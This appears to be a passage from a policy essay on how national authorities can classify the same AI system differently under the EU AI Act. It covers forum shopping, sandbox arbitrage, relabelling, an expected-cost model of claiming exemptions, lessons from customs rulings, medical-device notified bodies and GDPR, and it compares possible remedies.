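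A proposal needs 75% of the voting authorities to pass the final vote, and authorities that abstain or do not reply count as agreeing with the majority. The rules leave it unclear whether they are added to the majority before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose seven authorities vote yes, five vote no and 15 do not reply. If only the votes cast are counted, the proposal has 58% support and fails. If the silent authorities are added first, it has 22 of 27, or 81%, and passes. A published agreement may therefore have less active support than it appears to.

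It is hard to tell how often authorities use the procedure or how long real cases take. The Commission keeps a list of cases and their progress but circulates it within the working group. The manual includes only cases that ended in an entry. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Borderline Manual for Medical Devices* describes the manual as unfinished and not legally binding.

The manual seems to have been updated slowly. Under the 2021 procedure, the Commission should update it every three months, which would have allowed about 17 updates by September 2025. The European Commission's *MDCG endorsed documents and other guidance* page shows that the manual had reached version 4 by then. One version can contain many cases, so the number of versions does not measure the number of disputes, but a manufacturer could clearly wait much longer than the planned five and a half months for a published answer about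 its product.

Because the manual is not binding, an authority that loses the vote can keep its own view. Article 4 of the Medical Devices Regulation goes further and lets the Commission issue a binding decision on whether a product is a medical device. The old directive contained a similar power. Bristows' *First Borderline Decision of the EU Commission* (2016) reports that the Commission released the draft of its first such decision on 22 February 2016, more than two years after Lyocentre, and suggests that this power might be the only way to resolve the impasse left by the ruling. In the Hamburg case, the two companies agreed that the app was a device and disputed only its class, so Article 4 would not have settled the case as they argued it.

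The December 2025 proposal would write the Helsinki procedure into law and give the Commission and expert panels a stronger role, but the authorities did not need legislation to start the procedure. Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act could adopt a similar practice in their AI Board subgroup. They could circulate an anonymised description of a hiring tool that ticks off job requirements, then publish the majority's answer. Denmark could then question a lenient Irish view before any country had banned the tool, which Articles 79 to 81 do not allow. A binding answer would be harder to obtain because the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 4. The Commission could not rule on the tool until a country had restricted it and an objection had followed.

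## Can companies shop for a lighter classification?

If authorities can classify the same product differently, a company has an incentive to seek out the authority most likely to agree with it. This is called forum shopping, and it works best when a favourable decision in one country counts in all the others. Under the AI Act, an Irish opinion that a hiring tool is exempt does not bind Italy or Denmark. A lenient authority therefore helps a company less than it would under customs law or the GDPR. Changing the product, or how the company describes it, is usually more effective.

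### What a company can choose

| Choice | Possible gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Country of establishment or of an EU representative | A sympathetic local authority | Every authority can review products on its own market |
| Notified body | A less demanding assessment | Few AI systems need one |
| Regulatory sandbox | Early guidance and protection from some fines | The company must follow an agreed plan |
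| Order of market entry | Sales before an active authority looks at the product | Later authorities can disagree |
| Stated purpose | A place outside Annex III or within the exemption | Authorities can compare the manual with the advertising |
| Product design | The same, or a different supervisor | The product may lose features that customers want |

A company can influence who examines its system by choosing where to locate, which notified body or sandbox to use, and which countries to enter first. Changing the system's purpose or design affects what the examiner finds in all 27 EU countries at once.

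Moving headquarters achieves little by itself, because the Act applies to providers wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there, but other EU countries can still act wherever that representative is based. A sympathetic home authority helps mainly in practice, because Italy, for example, would struggle to enforce an EU-wide correction against an Irish company without Ireland's help.

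A company can delay a review by choosing which country to enter first. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Austria had not appointed any market surveillance authority. A company could start selling in such a country, or start in Ireland and show other authorities the favourable advice it received there. Neither step would prevent a review once the product reached Italy.

Regulatory sandboxes offer more scope for shopping. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which providers exploit differences between sandboxes and some sandboxes attract far more interest than others. It also warns that sandbox guidance could conflict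 with the Act's technical standards.

The prediction is plausible because the benefits of a sandbox extend across borders. Article 58(2)(g) requires the Commission's sandbox rules to give participation in one country the same legal effects throughout the EU. Article 57(12) rules out fines under the Act for participants that follow the sandbox plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance. That guidance could make a later penalty less likely, although it is not a binding classification.

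The same study notes that the EU could have relied solely on EU-wide sandboxes for particular sectors. EU legislators took a smaller step in 2026, when they added governance to the common sandbox rules the Commission must write and let the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

### Redesigning and relabelling

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of the Act but defeats its purpose. A company might add a human reviewer so that its software seems less autonomous, or put a layer of ordinary rules on top of a model so that the product looks like traditional software. It might also present a product for schools as a general-purpose model. These are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act and rely partly on precedents from other fields. For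 example, after the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules.

Having a recruiter approve every rejection does not take a ranking tool out of Annex III, which applies with or without human oversight. A company is more likely to get a lighter classification by adding a layer of rules over the model, because the Act's exclusion for human-written rules is unclear. But an authority that assessed the whole product would still find the model underneath.

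A genuine redesign can be what legislators wanted. If the Irish company removes the ticks from its hiring tool, so that recruiters see only what applicants wrote, the software no longer evaluates anyone. The software would still evaluate applicants if the company kept the ticks and just renamed them "reading aids".

EU Reporter's *Weaknesses and loopholes in #EUCustoms controls, say EU Auditors* (2017) describes a similar form of fraud in customs, where importers can pay less duty by declaring goods under a classification with a lower rate. This can work even when the customs office is not lenient, as long as it fails to check the declaration.

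### When does claiming an exemption pay?

Suppose the high-risk duties would cost a company K. It could instead claim that its system is not high-risk. If an authority successfully challenges the claim, the company pays a penalty F and must still comply, so it pays K + F in total. If q is the probability of a successful challenge, the expected cost of claiming the exemption is q(K + F). Claiming is cheaper than complying when:

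q(K + F) < K, or q < K/(K + F)

With illustrative values of K = €200,000 and F = €1 million, the threshold is 200,000/1,200,000, or about 17%. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into compliance, which would raise the threshold to about 29%.

F should include lost sales and damaged reputation as well as the fine. For small companies, the fine alone may deter very little. An SME with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €60,000, for breaching a high-risk duty. If the fine were its only loss, its threshold would be about 77%, so it would save money on average by claiming the exemption even with a 75% chance of losing.

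Selling in more countries raises the chance that an authority will successfully challenge the claim. If each authority independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n authorities succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>.

| Countries where the system is on sale | Chance of a successful challenge | Expected cost of claiming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | €60,000 |
| 3 | 14% | €171,000 |
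| 4 | 19% | €223,000 |
| 10 | 40% | €482,000 |

Complying costs €200,000, so the claim saves money only if the company sells in three or fewer countries. A lenient home authority hardly helps a company that sells in many countries. Even if the Irish authority never challenged anyone, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine authorities would challenge the claim successfully.

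The calculation counts the penalty only once. This simplification is reasonable because, under Article 99(7), authorities must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same infringement.

The protection disappears if authorities defer to each other. If nine of them accept the first one's decision, the chance of a successful challenge falls back to 5%, and the company will try to have the most lenient authority decide first. If that authority challenges only 1% of claims, the expected cost of claiming is €12,000.

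Even authorities that don't mean to defer may not act independently, because they may all read the same Commission guidelines, respond to the same press reports or overlook the same obscure product. For ten countries, the real probability would then be between 5% and 40%.

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts bodies that divide the work by sector as well as by country, so the total is a poor guide to how many will examine a given system. A hiring tool would normally come before one authority in each country. Spain's draft law, for instance, would give a single agency the high-risk systems in the first five areas of Annex III, which include recruitment.

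### Shopping for customs rulings

Customs law shows what can happen when one country's classification binds the rest. The duty on imported goods depends on their tariff code, and an importer unsure of the code can ask a national customs authority for a ruling, called Binding Tariff Information (BTI). The ruling applies throughout the EU, so an importer could apply in several countries and use the most favourable answer everywhere, a practice known as BTI shopping.

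The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 2/2008 concerning Binding Tariff Information (BTI)* (2008) examined how six countries issued these rulings. Customs officers were supposed to check whether an applicant had already applied elsewhere for the same goods. Officers in Denmark mostly had not checked, and those in Germany and Greece had not documented any checks. Hungary had caught some applicants shopping and refused them, but it did not enter the refusals in the shared database, so another country would not have known about them.

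The auditors showed that importers could shop for a classification and that some tried, but gave no figure for how often they succeeded. Between 2004 and 2006, only 156 classification disputes reached the committee where member states resolved them, although national authorities issued more than 46,000 rulings in 2006 alone. Some of the 156 were probably honest disagreements, and importers who shopped successfully would have had no reason to report it.

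In 2006, Ireland issued 1,626 rulings and Italy only 236. Importers looking for favourable answers could explain the gap, but so could differences in trade or in how readily local businesses ask for rulings.

Disagreements took a long time to resolve. In two cases from 2005, one country's consultation with Belgium took almost a year. The committee often postponed cases because it lacked information, and the Commission thought its six-month deadline for adopting a measure was unrealistic.

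The EU kept the rulings but changed importers' incentives. At the time of the audit, importers did not have to declare a ruling, so they could withhold an unfavourable one. A ruling now binds its holder as well as the authorities, and the holder must declare it. According to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)*, an importer must apply where it is legally established or intends to import or export the goods. Rulings generally last three years instead of six, anyone can search them in a public database, and the Commission can require a country to revoke one.

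Authorities can also refuse repeat applicants. HMRC, the British tax authority, issues tariff rulings for Northern Ireland. According to its *Apply for a Binding Tariff Information decision*, it may refuse anyone who has applied for a ruling on the same goods in an EU country.

Despite these measures, the European Commission (2025) still aimed to prevent BTI shopping when it revised its guidance for customs authorities. Authorities still issue around 40,000–45,000 BTI rulings a year, according to the International Trade Institute's *Revised Guidelines for the Binding Tariff Information (BTI) Process Now Released*.

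Under the AI Act, a provider has less to gain from shopping for a lighter classification, because one national authority's advice doesn't bind the others. But a provider could ask the Irish and Danish authorities for advice and mention only the favourable reply in Italy. There is no shared record of requests where the Italian authority could find the other reply.

### Choosing a notified body

Notified bodies create a similar incentive because a certificate from one of them lets a manufacturer sell throughout the EU, and the manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees. The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, made this arrangement notorious.

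For years, PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions*, the fraud went undetected until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance. An unusually high number of early ruptures eventually prompted an investigation.

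French authorities had inspected PIP in 1996 and 2001. A review by ANSM (2020), the French agency for medicines and medical devices, reports that they found the company's response to the second inspection satisfactory and scheduled no others in the following years. TÜV, the notified body that PIP had chosen, was responsible for the regular checks.

PIP is weak evidence of forum shopping, because the company deceived its notified body and nothing in these reports shows that it chose TÜV for being lenient. The case is better evidence of the danger of deferring to one assessor, whose approval became the main safeguard for patients in every country where the implants were sold.

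Later checks showed that some notified bodies were much weaker than others, which would give companies a reason to shop around. The European Commission reports that teams carried out 25 voluntary joint assessments of notified bodies in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014. At one body, according to EU Reporter, a check of 689 certificates led to 45 being suspended and 18 withdrawn, about 9% in total. Another body lost the ability to issue certificates. Inspectors are more likely to recheck certificates at a body they already distrust, so the 9% is not an average across notified bodies.

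The EU responded by making assessors more alike, but it still let manufacturers choose between them. Since 2013, a joint team that includes a Commission expert has assessed each body seeking designation for medical devices, according to a post on LexBlog. The Commission also recommended unannounced audits of manufacturers.

There were about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2013, according to McGuireWoods' *EU Regulation Medical Devices Changes Continue* (2013). The number then fell because some could not meet the new rules, some withdrew after an audit and others merged, according to *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. Some of the weakest bodies therefore probably disappeared, although fewer bodies can also mean longer waits for manufacturers.

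Under the AI Act, this kind of shopping would mainly affect how strictly a high-risk system is assessed, not whether it is high-risk. It matters mainly for medical AI and other regulated products. Bodies already notified under product law may assess AI in those products on certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

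Location matters more under the GDPR, because it determines which authority leads a company's cross-border cases. Advisers market Ireland for this purpose. Michalsons, a law firm, explains how an organisation can obtain a one-stop-shop in Ireland, but stresses that the organisation must take its decisions about data there, not just have a postal address.

Some surveys suggest that regulation influences where companies locate. In 2021, the Irish law firm William Fry asked businesses what determined their choice of location. Data regulation ranked first, while the tax rate, which had led the firm's previous survey, fell to eighth place, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Legal framework is crucial part of location search for enterprise* (2021).

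This does not show that companies wanted a lenient regulator, since they could equally have wanted a predictable or experienced one. In the earlier survey, William Fry's *Europe for Big Data* (2016), 76% of respondents agreed that tighter controls over data were the best way forward. However, people may give more respectable reasons in a survey than in a board meeting.

William Fry also has an interest in the answer, since it advises companies that move to Ireland. Its *Spotlight* calls regulatory forum shopping a "natural consequence" of differences between countries and praises the Irish regulator's reputation.

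Tax is at least as plausible an explanation. In a SecurityWeek report, Alex Cobham of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, calls Ireland a tax haven and argues that it depends too heavily on a few American multinationals to risk antagonizing them. According to the report, there was no suggestion that the government had interfered with the data protection authority, but the authority received little of the tax revenue from technology companies. An authority can be slow because it is short of money, even if nobody has asked it to be lenient.

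The timing also suggests that the GDPR was not the original reason Google and Facebook chose Dublin. Google opened its office there in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, about a decade before the GDPR applied. The one-stop-shop may have given them a reason to stay, or to keep their decisions about data in Dublin.

Research has not separated these motives. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review, describes the empirical evidence on EU data protection law in general as modest and widely scattered. No published study appears to compare companies that moved to Ireland with similar ones that went elsewhere while accounting for tax, language and staff. It is therefore possible but unproven that companies chose Ireland for weak GDPR enforcement.

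### The opposite risks

The same uncertainty can lead a cautious company to classify its system as high-risk unnecessarily. Suppose the Irish company believes its tool is exempt but sees a 25% chance that an authority will successfully challenge this. With the earlier figures, claiming the exemption has an expected cost of €300,000, against €200,000 for compliance, so the company would save money by meeting duties it thinks do not apply.

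Over-classification gives applicants a better-tested tool, but it also takes money from other work. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance could add as much as 17% to the development costs of affected AI projects. A company that relies on automated advice may be especially prone to over-classification, since the language models in the appliedAI Institute's study erred mainly in that direction.

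A company might also keep a product out of a country. In the example with a 5% chance per authority, a company selling in three countries has an expected cost of about €171,000 if it claims the exemption. If it enters a fourth, full compliance becomes cheaper, at €200,000. The company therefore has a financial reason to stay out of the fourth country unless it expects to earn at least €29,000 there. Customers in small countries are the most likely to go without the product, because their markets bring in the least.

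There seem to be no published figures on how many AI products have been withheld because their classification was uncertain. Known delays often have other causes. When Apple postponed its AI features in the EU in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

Independent supervisors duplicate each other's work. If Ireland, Italy and Denmark each request the technical file and test the hiring tool, the company answers similar questions three times and the public pays for three investigations. Sharing one investigation would avoid this, but a mistake in it would affect all three countries.

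The 2026 amendments reduce duplication between the AI Act and product law. A system covered by both a listed product law and Annex III only has to go through the product law's assessment procedure. Assessment bodies can make a single application for designation where the product law provides for one, and the Commission must ask for technical standards that help companies comply with both sets of rules. These changes do not prevent two national authorities from examining the same system separately.

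### Can disagreement be useful?

Some variation between countries may help regulators learn. Suppose Ireland exempts tools that tick job requirements and Italy treats them as high-risk. After two years, the authorities could compare complaints, hiring results and compliance costs. They couldn't make that comparison if every country had adopted the Irish view from the start. The Commission argued similarly in its reply to the European Court of Auditors that customs rulings bring differences of opinion to light so that authorities can resolve them.

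The argument is stronger for enforcement methods than for interpretations of the law. Authorities can reasonably try different ways of testing software or finding undeclared systems, then copy whichever works best. But an applicant in Milan and one in Dublin have the same rights under Annex III, and if their authorities experiment with different interpretations, one of them loses protection in the meantime. And authorities can learn from each other's conclusions only if they publish them.

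### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Legal basis | Proposed for the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding advance rulings | Staff to examine every application | Needs an amendment, since authorities can now give only advice | A weaker version, in 2023 |
| Published exemption decisions | Writing up cases and removing trade secrets | Voluntary publication may be possible; a duty needs an amendment | Not prominently; companies already register claimed exemptions |
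| A lead authority | Delay, and reliance on one country | Needs an amendment | Yes, in 2023 |
| Central decisions | A larger AI Office | Exists for some systems; needs an amendment for the rest | Yes, and partly adopted |

An advance ruling would give the Irish company certainty before it sold its tool. The customs system shows that authorities can issue rulings in large numbers, but four of the six countries in the 2008 audit took longer than the recommended three to four weeks. Software would be harder to assess than most goods, because its developers can change it after the ruling and its effect depends on how customers use it. If each national ruling applied throughout the EU, legislators would need safeguards against companies shopping for favourable rulings, including a record of refused and withdrawn applications.

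The European Parliament proposed a weaker form of advance review in its negotiating position of June 2023. A provider that believed its Annex III system did not pose a significant risk would have had to notify the national authority, or the AI Office if it intended the system for two or more countries. The authority would then have had three months to object. The provider of a tool sold in Ireland, Italy and Denmark would have had to notify the AI Office, so it could not have chosen a national authority. But the lack of an objection would not have been a binding clearance, and regulators would have had to review every notification. The final Act relies on self-assessment instead.

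Publishing exemption decisions would cost much less. An authority could describe the tool and explain why it accepted or rejected the exemption, leaving out confidential details. Other authorities could then spot inconsistent decisions, and companies could see what qualifies. Other authorities might copy the first published answer, which would bring back the problem of deference, but the published reasoning would make a weak decision easier to challenge.

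The recent trend has been towards less disclosure. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI would have ended the registration of exempt systems. The European Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement, but with less information in each entry.

A lead authority would reduce duplicated investigations, but it could encourage companies to shop for a lighter classification, which the current system discourages. If the lead were always in the provider's home country, where a provider is based would start to matter, as it does under the GDPR. The European Parliament's 2023 position avoided this by giving the lead to the country where the infringement took place. That rule is less helpful when the same tool operates in ten countries at once. The final Act has no general lead authority, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the AI Board's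 tasks as limited to advice and coordination.

Central decisions would do the most to prevent companies from shopping between countries. The 2026 amendments already give the AI Office sole charge of some systems, and the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment those systems need before sale. The legislators call in the recitals for enough permanent staff with the right expertise, but they don't set a number. Extending central decisions to every disputed hiring tool and credit score would be expensive, and one mistaken decision would apply everywhere. Customs officials have considered the same trade-off. The idea of a single EU body to issue all tariff rulings came up in one country that the European Court of Auditors visited, but the auditors wanted a thorough study of its costs and benefits first.

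Partial centralisation also leaves companies a choice of supervisor, because who supervises a hiring tool can depend on whose model it uses. A large company that already has a model could consider this when deciding whether to use it in the tool, though few companies would build a model just to come under the AI Office.

These remedies would do less against a company that relabels its product. The company would not apply for a ruling, and if it claimed that the product was outside Annex III altogether, it would not have to register either. Authorities would have to find the product through complaints, inspections or the company's own advertising.
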